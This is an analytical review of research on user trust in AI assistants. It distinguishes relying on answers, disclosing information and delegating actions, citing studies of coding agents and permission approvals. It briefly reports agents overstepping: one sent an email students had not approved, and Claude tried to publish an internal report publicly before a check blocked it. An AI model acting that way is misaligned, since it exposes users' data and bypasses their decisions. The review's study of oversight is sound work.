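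The correlation between reliance and disclosure rose as the trainees got to know each other, from 0.38 in week 1 and 0.37 in week 4 to 0.48 in week 10 and 0.64 in week 12. The questionnaires also became slightly more consistent, but that explains only a little of the increase.

The overlap between reliance and disclosure seems to depend partly on how long people have known each other. One plausible reason is that working with people provides evidence about several of their qualities at once. A trainee who asks a colleague for help with a spreadsheet learns whether the colleague understands spreadsheets and whether the colleague laughs at her for asking. Confiding may also lead directly to reliance, if the person who hears about a problem then helps to solve it. A study of strangers may therefore make reliance and disclosure look more separate than they later become.

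Some people are more trusting than others in general, which could also make reliance and disclosure correlate from the first day. The trainees' general propensity to trust predicted their initial willingness to rely (0.23) and to disclose (0.21) about equally, but not how fast either grew. However, this propensity seems to explain little of the correlation. If it were the only thing reliance and disclosure shared, coefficients of this size would produce a correlation of only about 0.05, compared with the 0.38 in week 1.

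### A test with an AI system

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues later surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), 66% intentionally used AI with some regularity, but only 46% were willing to trust it. The 46% figure can't show how many of those people would act on an AI's answer but not tell it about their health, or the reverse.

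The closest experimental test so far is *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 306 English speakers a system called TransLingo, which appeared to translate English texts into Chinese and back but actually displayed texts that had all been prepared in advance. Participants could compare the original with the final English version.

Some participants saw simple stories, and others saw difficult passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. The final version was either a ChatGPT paraphrase that prioritised easy reading, or the same paraphrase after a researcher restored some of the lost content. Participants rated the quality of the output and their trust in TransLingo, then said how comfortable they would be using it to translate personal information on 36 topics, from favourite foods to finances.

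For the simple stories, participants who saw the more faithful versions rated their trust at 7.43 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.70 for those who saw the paraphrases, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. For the text by Marcus Aurelius, trust hardly differed, perhaps because participants could not easily tell what the paraphrases had left out. Faithful output had no statistically reliable effect on willingness to disclose with either kind of text. However, people who trusted the system more were more willing to disclose, with coefficients from 0.36 for disclosing economic and social status to 0.57 for work or studies.

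Mao and colleagues conclude that judging a system's output and deciding what to tell it are separate matters that call for different kinds of help from the interface. Their design advice may well be right, but the experiment is weak evidence that the two are separate. With the simple stories, participants who saw faithful output were more willing to disclose in all six areas of life that the questions covered. Based on the study's averages and standard deviations, these differences were between 0.25 and 0.35 standard deviations, not much smaller than the 0.40 for trust. In two areas, the difference would have been significant without the correction that Mao and colleagues properly made for running six tests.

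An experiment of this size would also usually miss the expected effect on disclosure, since only 148 people saw the simple stories. If disclosure rises with trust as steeply as the coefficients suggest, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations in trust should produce a difference of roughly 0.14 to 0.23 in disclosure. The results are therefore consistent with faithful output raising trust and trust raising disclosure, but also with disclosure having causes of its own.

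Mao and colleagues also collected the data for the paraphrases and the faithful versions in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025, when many people were becoming more familiar with AI. They randomly assigned participants to a simple or a difficult text, but not to the paraphrase or the faithful version. A general change in attitudes to AI would probably have affected both kinds of text, so it doesn't easily explain a difference in trust that appeared with only one. But the difference between the two kinds of text in the effect on trust was only just statistically significant.

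Participants in the study said how comfortable they would be entering personal text, but they did not actually disclose anything or rely on anything. Zhang and Zhu found that trust may not increase what people actually tell a chatbot. The trust questions were mostly about accuracy, so they measured something close to cognition-based trust, and the study did not test whether anyone would send a translated letter without having it checked. Participants also did not need a translator, since the original and final texts were both in their own language.

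### From colleagues to assistants

Competence and disclosure seem more closely linked in the translation study than in Study 1 of Gill and colleagues, where cognition-based trust and willingness to disclose correlated at only 0.17. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and some of the association with TransLingo could come from people who rate everything highly. But there is good reason to expect a closer link with an assistant, because people often tell it things to get help, and better help makes telling it more worthwhile. Nora gets a better settlement proposal by telling an assistant what her husband earns, while Peter's drawings don't improve when someone tells him about a failing relationship. If the assistant kept getting the arithmetic wrong, Nora might stop giving it the figures, however safe she thought they were.

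Closeness may matter less when people confide in a machine. If people fear a machine's judgement less than a person's, as Gratch and colleagues found, a machine may offer some of the safety they otherwise look for in a friend. Nora can therefore tell it about the affair without feeling any affection for it, and her answers to a questionnaire on affect-based trust might not predict that she would.

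Users could also feel close to the wrong party. Peter hears the secret and decides what to do with it, so it makes sense to ask whether he cares. A user who feels close to an assistant has learned little about its provider, which may decide what happens to the information, so the inventory's disclosure questions would need separate versions for the assistant and the provider. Some of its reliance questions would also need rewriting, since it is unclear what it would mean for an assistant to support someone in a difficult situation at work.

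Among the trainees, reliance and disclosure became more closely related over time, but this may not happen with AI assistants. People often find out when a colleague has gossiped, but the user of an assistant may never find out who has read the conversations, even while seeing new evidence of its competence every day. After a year, Nora would know a great deal about how often the assistant gets dates wrong and might know no more than on the first day about what happens to the salary figures.

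The general finding that reliance and disclosure can respond differently to the same cause therefore seems more likely to carry over to AI assistants than the findings about particular causes. None of these studies varied both the competence and the warmth of an AI assistant and then recorded what people accepted from it and what they told it.

The effect of closeness on reliance would be the most worrying if it did carry over to AI assistants. In all three experiments, people were more willing to rely on an incompetent colleague if they felt close to them. Average willingness was 5.30 with closeness versus 4.70 without it in Study 1, 3.38 versus 2.77 in Study 2, and 2.70 versus 2.23 in Study 3. Participants knew the colleague did poor work or made careless mistakes because the researchers had told them so or asked them to think of someone who did. A user whose assistant has been kind about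 her divorce might check the dates it gives her less carefully for the same reason, even though its kindness is no evidence that the dates are right.

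## Letting an assistant act

If Nora accepts a filing date from her assistant without checking it but files the papers herself, she may still notice that the date is a Sunday. She loses that last chance to catch the mistake if she lets the assistant file them. This is delegation, because she gives the assistant authority to act without her performing each step. People often call an assistant that can do this an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

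### Delegation and consultation

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes delegation from consultation. Someone who consults an AI asks for information or suggestions but keeps control of the final decision, such as by asking for trip ideas and then choosing among them. Someone who delegates transfers the decision to the AI, such as by adopting its answer or using its text without revising it.

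This draws the line between reliance and delegation differently from the definition above. When Nora copies the assistant's date into her calendar, Biswas and colleagues would say she has delegated. By the definitions used here, she has relied on the answer, because she still does everything that follows from it herself. Their distinction helps separate reliance from mere use, but it puts Nora's calendar entry in the same category as an email the assistant sends while she is asleep.

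Their experiment comes closer to delegation than their definition requires. They asked 240 American adults 30 questions each, on grammar, travel planning and the content of pictures. Before each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer for them. They saw the AI's answer only afterwards, so they could not reject a bad one. But only part of a bonus of up to £3 was at stake.

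People who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often. In the model that included both beliefs about the AI and self-confidence, rating the AI 10 points more accurate (out of 100) went with about 21% higher odds of handing over the question, while rating their own confidence 10 points higher went with about 14% lower odds. Beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks, even though its accuracy differed widely (30% on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures). Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

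These findings about delegation look similar to those about reliance. Patton's ship experiment also found that people used an aid less when they were confident they could manage without it. If delegation has causes of its own, researchers are more likely to find them in experiments where the AI can do something participants would regret.

### Reading, drafting and sending

"Letting the assistant handle my email" could mean several different things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offer a way to separate them in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Their model divides what a machine can do into four functions, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

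| Function | What the assistant would do for Nora | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Read her inbox and find the lawyer's messages | Exposure of whatever else is in the inbox |
| Information analysis | Work out that the lawyer needs an answer about the house by Friday | A misreading that Nora believes |
| Decision and action selection | Decide that she should reply, and draft the reply | A bad reply that Nora approves |
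| Action implementation | Send the reply | An email she would not have sent |

Automating the reading mostly involves disclosure, automating the analysis and drafting mostly involves reliance, and automating the sending involves delegation. Each function can also be automated to a different degree. Nora could paste in a single message, have the assistant draft a reply, and send it herself. An ordinary holiday auto-reply, by contrast, sends messages without approval but does not analyze the ones it answers.

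Parasuraman and colleagues also describe ten levels of automation. At the first, the human does everything, and at the second, the computer offers a full set of options. At the fourth, the computer suggests one option, such as a draft that Nora copies and sends. At the fifth, it carries out the suggestion if she approves. At the sixth, it gives her a limited time to object, so the email might go in ten minutes unless she cancels it. At the seventh, it sends the email and then tells her, and at the tenth, it acts without regard to her.

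A simple test of how much Nora has delegated is what happens if she does nothing. The email stays in the drafts folder at the fifth level but goes to the lawyer at the sixth. She has delegated something at both levels, since the assistant does the sending, but only at the sixth can the email go out without her deciding anything about that particular email.

Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the scale, expressed concern in 2000 that people had taken it more seriously than expected. In a paper hosted by the STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a one-dimensional scale like this can represent only situations where more automation means less human control. His objection seems right for agents. An assistant that sends Nora's routine emails by itself, shows her each one and stops the moment she tells it to is both highly automated and fairly easy to control.

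Users also have only partial control over how far up the scale an assistant operates. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, which need not increase with its capability. If Nora's email program offers only "draft" and "send automatically", her choice between them is a rough measure of what she would trust the assistant to do.

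### A third dimension or a strong form of reliance

Gillespie's inventory treats delegation as part of reliance, but there is good reason to separate them, because delegation removes the human decision between a wrong answer and the damage it causes. Removing that decision may also change how people pay attention. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots, who responded faster on a monitoring measure when they controlled the weapon's release than when the computer did everything.

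Some delegated actions are also impossible to undo. Nora can delete a bad paragraph from her notes, but she can't take back an email the assistant has sent to her husband's lawyer. Delegated actions don't have to be irreversible, however. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million agent actions to be so.

The difference in scope seems more fundamental. Nora can look at an answer before she uses it, but authority to act covers actions she hasn't thought of yet. If she tells the assistant to sort out the school holidays, it might write to her husband, his lawyer or the school, when she may have had only one of these in mind.

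In *Assistant or Actor?*, twenty computer science undergraduates reacted strongly to a problem of this kind. They used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages, for five tasks in a test environment with invented documents. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
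|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 commented on this. The researchers call the reaction "delegation regret", which is users' regret that the agent went beyond what they would have authorised, even if it did the job well. One student admitted telling it to send the email but still thought "there should exist a guardrail".

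The researchers interpret the results as showing that irreversibility and visibility to other people together matter more than high stakes. They had classed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, yet students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the schedule. But the agent only identified the right file and never submitted the assignment, so the comparison is closer to one between reliance and delegation. Students' wish for the agent to ask first, which protects them from an unwanted action, was about two points higher for the email than for any other task. Their wish to check the result, which protects them from a wrong answer, did not differ significantly between tasks.

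With only 20 students, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference in how much they wanted to check. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the fall in trust may reflect a worse email. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and only one task involved sending anything, so the results can't separate the effect of delegation in general from that of emailing a professor. The evidence for regret is even weaker, because some of it comes from asking students about the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, which invites complaints.

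Delegation can also reasonably be seen as just reliance with more at stake. When Nora tells an agent to send an email and goes to bed, she is relying on it in Goldberg's broad sense, because she acts on the supposition that the agent will send it. Mayer and colleagues' model can explain most of the students' behaviour too, since the same level of trust could outweigh the perceived risk of accepting a schedule but not the risk of emailing a professor. The fall in reported trust is harder to explain this way, but the students may have been rating the situation as much as the agent.

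A better test would look for causes that affect delegation but not reliance, or the reverse. An "undo" button that recalled any email within an hour should make people more willing to let an assistant send email, but it gives them no reason to believe more of its answers. Links to sources might make people believe more answers without making them more willing to let the assistant send email. None of these studies ran such a test. Delegation is worth measuring separately because it exposes people to a different risk, but the evidence that it has separate psychological causes is still weak.

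### What people would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person read one scenario from each of nine areas of life and said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The scale ran from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

Average willingness was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Across all scenarios, 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none". After adjusting for many other factors, people who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted it to do more of the task, by about half a point (0.47). This relationship is much closer than most of those between trust and reliance reported earlier. But the survey measured intentions, and people rated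 their trust and their willingness for the same imagined scenario a few questions apart. Some scenarios, such as suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms, also describe advice more than action.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that a single scale from "human does it" to "AI does it" is too crude. They separate execution (how much of the task the AI performs), collaboration (how involved the human remains), leadership (how far the AI directs the work) and authority (whether important actions still need a human's approval). One participant, for instance, wanted to give an AI a lot of the execution but very little authority. It would find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

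The statistical evidence for this scheme is mixed. People who wanted the AI to lead also wanted it to do more (0.20), but ratings of collaboration were unrelated to how much they wanted it to do (0.01). However, people rated how much collaboration the task needed to succeed, not how much they wanted. Authority had no rating scale and was assessed from written comments. People explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say in only 8.8% of these comments, but others may have taken that authority for granted. The OpenClaw students, for example, saw no need to forbid the agent from sending emails they hadn't seen until it sent one.

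People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it (−0.08 per point). Nora might completely trust an assistant to write her daughter's birthday message and still refuse to let it, so her refusal would not be evidence of distrust.

### Why delegation usually involves disclosure

When Nora told the assistant about her divorce, she chose what to say one sentence at a time. To let it email her lawyer, she would probably have to connect her email account, which might contain ten years of messages, including things she has forgotten and things other people told her in confidence. Delegation can therefore involve a much larger and less deliberate disclosure than any conversation.

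Coding agents also need access. Anthropic studied why Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer, stops on its own, and found that in about 12% of cases it was asking for passwords, tokens or other access it lacked. Before the study in *Assistant or Actor?*, 14 of the 20 students named the privacy of their files or accounts as a concern. Several were then uneasy that the agent had read unrelated financial documents while looking for a tuition deadline, although they knew the documents were synthetic.

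An agent can also pass information on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, Claude would have made the report public without anyone at the company deciding to disclose it.

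Delegation usually depends on disclosure, but not the reverse. Nora has disclosed a great deal without delegating anything, but she could delegate very little about her divorce without disclosing something. One exception would be asking an agent to collect the opening hours of every courthouse in the state. For most personal tasks, though, measures of disclosure and delegation will tend to rise together because delegating requires disclosing, whatever people feel about the assistant.

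It also makes a refusal to delegate hard to interpret. Nora may be afraid that the assistant will concede the house, or she may not want its provider to see her inbox. Researchers could find out by letting her grant permission to read and permission to send separately. If she let the assistant read her email but not send any, her main worry would be what it might do. If she let it send messages that she had pasted in but not read her inbox, she would be more worried about what the provider could see.

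Wheeler and colleagues found that concern about privacy had almost no association with how much people wanted an AI to do (0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.04). An interval that narrow rules out all but a very small direct association. But the analysis held trust constant, so it would not detect people delegating less because privacy worries had lowered their trust in an AI. The respondents also didn't have to connect any accounts, and someone willing to assign their finances to a hypothetical agent might hesitate to give a real one their bank password.

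### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code provides some of the best evidence on what people do with a real agent. At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

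Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. If automatic approval were a sign of trust and interruption a sign of distrust, experienced users would both trust Claude more and trust it less than new users.

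Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. A user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse permission instead. Once actions run without needing approval, interrupting is the main way to stop a mistake.

That is plausible, but probably not the whole explanation. Suppose the share of automatic sessions rose from 20% to 40%, while the interruption rate within each kind of session stayed the same and both kinds had equally many turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when approving manually and 21% when approving automatically. A twentyfold difference seems too large. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, or may have learned to recognise when Claude is going wrong.

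Many interruptions have little to do with distrust. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. For example, Nora might stop an assistant halfway through an email because she remembers that the lawyer is on holiday, without having found any fault with the assistant.

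The rise in automatic approval is also uncertain evidence of growing trust. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. These people may have been keener to delegate from the start. Anthropic also notes that some users may have changed the default to suit preferences they already had.

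Anthropic staff seem to show the opposite trend. Between August and December 2025, their average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two results are compatible because this one follows a changing product over time and counts interventions per session. People may step in less when an agent improves, even if they step in more as they gain experience.

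Anthropic's data on other companies' agents suggest that approval also becomes impractical as work gets longer. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the true figures may be lower. On this evidence, people supervise the most complex tasks less closely than the simplest, possibly because nobody can approve a thousand steps one at a time.

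Coding is unusual because users can run a program to see whether it works, and most changes are easy to reverse. Users also get a lot of practice. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Someone who delegates one email a week to an assistant, and never hears how the recipient took it, would learn much more slowly when to intervene.

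### What an approval is worth

Even when people approve each action, they may give it little scrutiny. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate alone does not show carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

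Testers also became less careful as they went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each harmless request may have made the next seem safer, which would be a kind of growing trust. The testers may also have been bored, and we can't tell which from their clicks alone.

The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if people were three times as vigilant with their own files, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous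 commands.

A measure of trust can't count all 910 approvals of a dangerous command as the same behaviour. Some testers may have read the command and believed that Claude had a good reason for it. Others probably didn't read it, so on Luhmann's view they weren't trusting anyone. The software was asking for approval, which is the fifth of the ten levels, but a user who clicks "yes" without reading treats it as if it were at the seventh or higher.

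People don't treat every request this way. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Plans may be wrong more often, since they can misjudge what the user wants in a way that a command to list some files hardly can. But people may also find it easier to have an opinion about a plan, which matters for deciding what an agent should ask before acting.

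The automated check, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. In February, users who let Claude act without asking had usually chosen to, but new users who do so now may never have opened the settings. Delegation could therefore rise after August without any change in trust.

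### Delegating work one can't check

Delegation can also make later reliance less appropriate. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes with a coding agent, building a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so the participants had to devise a reasonable stand-in for leaving. Without guidance, the agent tended to build the stand-in from the same information it then used to make predictions, so the model's accuracy was high but meaningless.

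The researchers rated how much of the decision-making each person kept. People who kept more of it finished less of the task (rank correlation −0.59) but could better explain what they had made (0.73). Two designers completed every part of the task but scored zero on questions about how their model worked. Of the 15 people who produced a model, 11 had the circular model and none of them noticed, including four with relevant expertise.

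So the professionals who delegated most were often the least able to judge the result. Handing over the work deprives people of the knowledge they would need to check it, so reliance and delegation are connected here by something other than a common attitude. If Nora lets an assistant negotiate the holiday schedule over thirty emails, she will find it harder to tell whether the final version is fair than if she had written the emails herself.

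People's descriptions of how much they delegate also often differed from what they did. Before the session, participants rated their usual involvement on the same five-point scale that the researchers later used to rate how involved they were during it. Of the 12 participants with less expertise, seven were less involved than they had said and none were more involved. Of the eight experts, three were less involved and five were more involved. The task was unfamiliar and the time short, so some may have described their normal work accurately. Even so, a questionnaire alone would have misrepresented how involved participants were in this session.

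People who trusted the agent more were more confident in the result (correlation 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. The study included only 20 people from one company, so these correlations are imprecise, and Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses for larger studies.

The participant who trusted the agent least, a designer with little experience of data science, still handed the implementation to it. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," she said. "But I need to." She finished more than half of the task but reported little confidence in the result.

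## Should an evaluation report one trust score or several

Averaging this designer's trust rating with the amount of work she delegated would hide her discomfort. A company that only wants to know whether customers like its assistant could accept that. Someone who wants to know whether people use the assistant safely, and what to change if they don't, has more reason to report the figures separately.

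### The argument for separate scores

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A single score is informative only if the things it combines share causes and consequences.
2. Reliance, disclosure and delegation respond to different causes.
3. They lead to different harms.
4. So an evaluation should report them separately.

A score can be useful even when its components change for different reasons, so the claim about what makes a score informative is too strong. A consumer price index, for example, combines the prices of bread and rent. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a review of questionnaires about trust in machines, Razin and Feigh (2023) distinguish two kinds of construct, which helps explain how such a score can be useful. A reflective construct shows up in each item that measures it, as one temperature shows up on three thermometers. A formative construct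 is defined by the combination of its items, like the price index.

The parts of a formative trust score would not need to share causes, but the evaluator would need a way to weight them against each other. Statisticians can weight bread and rent by what households spend on each, because both cost money. There is no agreed figure for how many needlessly disclosed salaries are as bad as one missed filing deadline, and an evaluator who takes a plain average chooses one without defending it. The premise seems right in a weaker form, in which a single score is informative if its parts rise and fall together or if the evaluator can justify the weights.

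The evidence that reliance, disclosure and delegation have different causes is uneven. It is fairly good for reliance and disclosure between people, since workers in the last experiment by Gill and colleagues preferred to rely on one kind of colleague and confide in another. The translation study, which involved AI, was inconclusive. None of the studies described so far found a cause that changed delegation without changing reliance. This evidence therefore supports reporting two scores better than three.

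The causes may also differ between groups of people. In *Gender Differences in Interpersonal Trust*, Qiu, Kesebir and colleagues (2022) report four studies of work relationships, involving 4,727 people. They propose that feeling able to confide is a more fundamental part of trust for women than for men, and found that women were more sensitive to whether the other person was benevolent. If the same were true of trust in assistants, a warmer tone might raise women's average score more than men's, and a single trust score would not show which of reliance, disclosure and delegation had changed.

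The claim that the harms differ is true almost by definition, because a wrong decision, an exposed secret and an unwanted action are different things. But one accident can cause all three, as when the assistant emails Nora's husband's lawyer a wrong date and includes a line about her savings. If the three harms always came in the same proportions, one number would still be enough to track them.

The difference in harms matters because the remedies differ. A provider with excellent data security could still run an assistant that sends emails nobody approved. That seems a good enough reason to report delegation separately for now, despite the thin evidence about its causes. Reporting all three scores also preserves information that an average would lose, and readers can still calculate the average themselves.

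### The case for a single score

People who favour one score can argue that the behaviours are more closely related than they look, because researchers measure them with a lot of noise. The formula given earlier for the effect of noise also works in reverse:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

In Study 1 of Gill and colleagues, willingness to rely and willingness to disclose correlated at 0.50. The two scales had reliabilities of 0.67 and 0.71, where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation to 0.50 / √(0.67 × 0.71), or about 0.72, so the two would share about 52% of their variation instead of 25%. That is a large common factor, and it is reasonable to call it trust.

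The calculation assumes that noise in one measure is unrelated to noise in the other. This is doubtful, because each student rated all ten scenarios on the same 9-point scale in one sitting. A student who tends to give high ratings will seem more willing both to rely and to confide, and the correction magnifies any correlation this produces.

The correction also assumes that the reliabilities are right. Gill and colleagues estimated them with Cronbach's alpha, which is based on how consistently people answer the items in a scale. Razin and Feigh point out that alpha assumes every item is equally closely tied to the thing being measured. When that isn't so, alpha tends to be too low, which makes the correction too large. If the true reliabilities were both 0.80, the corrected correlation would be about 0.63. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. Even if we treat the reliabilities as exact,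 the 95% confidence interval for the correlation goes from 0.39–0.59 before the correction to 0.57–0.86 after it.

Part of the correlation between reliance and disclosure comes from how the researchers described Peter. Describing him as a friend raised both, which increased the correlation, while describing him as competent raised only reliance, which reduced it. The correlation among people who received the same description excludes these effects. Gill and colleagues don't report it, but their averages and standard deviations imply the figures below.

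| | Observed correlation | After correction | Among people given the same description | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Study 2 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Study 3 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

(The correction is larger in the last column because noise makes up more of the variation when everyone has read the same thing.)

Study 1 supports a single score slightly better than the 0.72 suggests. Study 3, which used real colleagues and had by far the most reliable scales (0.91 for both), supports it far less. I hesitate to treat any of these as the true correlation between relying and confiding, since it depends on which colleagues people have in mind. In an ordinary office, people often like the colleagues who are good at their jobs, so relying and confiding would be more strongly correlated than when an experimenter asks them to think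 of someone competent and cold.

A single score can also help predict whether people intend to follow a system's recommendations. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the twelve-item trust questionnaire described earlier, averaging all the items into one score. In their first study, 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helped choose a phone plan, or an app for medical diagnosis, and then said whether they would follow its recommendations. Statistical models combining the trust score with age, education, general tendency to trust and how well the system had performed explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions. The trust score was the only significant predictor. The questionnaire also has a three-item version, which is short enough to use repeatedly during a task.

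Those are good results for such a simple measure, but people gave both sets of answers within minutes and had only read about the system. "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are also close in meaning. Following recommendations is reliance, so the study provides no evidence that the score would predict disclosure or delegation.

The second study by McGrath and colleagues shows a different limitation. It varied the system's integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals, rather than its performance. For the virtual assistant, trust was 1.9 standard deviations lower when performance was poor and about 2.5 lower when integrity was poor. The score clearly responds to both, so a company that saw it fall would not know whether to fix the assistant's mistakes or stop it from favouring certain phone companies.

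### Why behaviours that correlate can change separately

Reliance and disclosure could be strongly correlated and still respond differently to a change in the assistant, just as tall people tend to be heavier than short people but a diet changes only their weight. Suppose 72% of the variation in each comes from a general trust in the assistant and the other 28% is specific to that behaviour. The two will correlate at 0.72. If the assistant then starts linking to its sources, and everyone accepts its answers 10 percentage points more often but confides exactly as much as before, the correlation will still be 0.72, because adding the same amount to everyone's reliance doesn't change the differences between people. A researcher could not have predicted this result from the correlation alone.

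Another questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, has separate subscales for qualities such as competence and benevolence. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) reports that the subscales often correlate above 0.50, and that statistical methods for grouping items typically find only two factors among them. Yet in an experiment for Ullman's dissertation, each subscale changed most in response to information about its own quality. When people learned that a robot or a person had been kind or unkind, for example, their ratings of benevolence changed more than their other ratings.

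The example is less impressive than it sounds, since telling people that a robot is kind and then asking them whether it is kind is almost bound to produce this result. But it does show that measures can be highly correlated and still respond differently. Malle and Ullman conclude that grouping correlated items is a poor way to decide whether subscales are distinct, and that researchers should test what each one predicts.

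Nearly all the correlations reported so far are across people, showing whether someone who relies more also confides more. An evaluation usually compares assistants, so the correlation across assistants matters more. Trusting people might rely on and confide in every assistant more than suspicious people do, even if the assistants people rely on most are the ones they confide in least. To find out, researchers would have to test perhaps twenty assistants on reliance, disclosure and delegation and see whether they ranked in roughly the same order on each. If they did, one score would be enough for choosing between them, but I don't know of anyone who has run this test.

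### Questionnaires compared with behaviour

The behaviours may look separate only because researchers measure them in different ways. If one study observes whether people accept an assistant's answers and another asks whether they would tell it a secret, the results may differ because of the methods.

This is a fair objection to some of the evidence. Patton and Wickens, for instance, found a weak relationship between trust ratings and dependence on automation, which is a reason to distinguish an attitude from a behaviour but not one behaviour from another. The objection doesn't apply to Gill and colleagues, whose participants rated their willingness to rely and their willingness to disclose on the same scale in the same session. But those participants didn't actually rely on or confide in anyone, so the separation might exist only in what people say.

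To rule out both possibilities, researchers could measure each behaviour in both ways in the same people, which psychologists call a multitrait-multimethod design. They would also need to change something at random. Suppose half the participants use an assistant that makes obvious factual errors. The two explanations predict different results:

| Effect of the errors on | If reliance and disclosure are separate | If the method is responsible |
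|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to rely | Falls | Falls |
| Stated willingness to disclose | Little change | Falls |
| Observed reliance | Falls | Little change |
| Observed disclosure | Little change | Little change |

If the behaviours are separate, showing a random half of each group the notice about staff reading conversations should produce the reverse pattern. The "undo" button for sent emails could test delegation in the same way. The errors should concern a subject unrelated to the one people might confide about. Otherwise, people could disclose less simply because the assistant's help no longer seems worth the trouble.

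The experiment would need about 430 people who encounter the errors and 430 who don't. If the errors have no effect on disclosure, groups of that size would give it an 80% chance of ruling out an effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the experiments described so far were much smaller.

### What the established questionnaires ask

An evaluator who wants a ready-made trust questionnaire will probably choose the one McGrath and colleagues tested, which Jian, Bisantz and colleagues introduced in 2000 in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The distrust statements include "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and the trust statements include "The system is dependable", "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system".

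None of the statements mentions telling the system anything or letting it act without supervision. "The system provides security" comes closest to disclosure, but Nora could take it to mean the security of her records, protection from hackers or burglar alarms. "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome" might make her think of an unwanted email, or only of bad advice. Familiarity is an odd thing to include, because after a year of catching the assistant's mistakes Nora would be very familiar with it, and that would raise her trust score.

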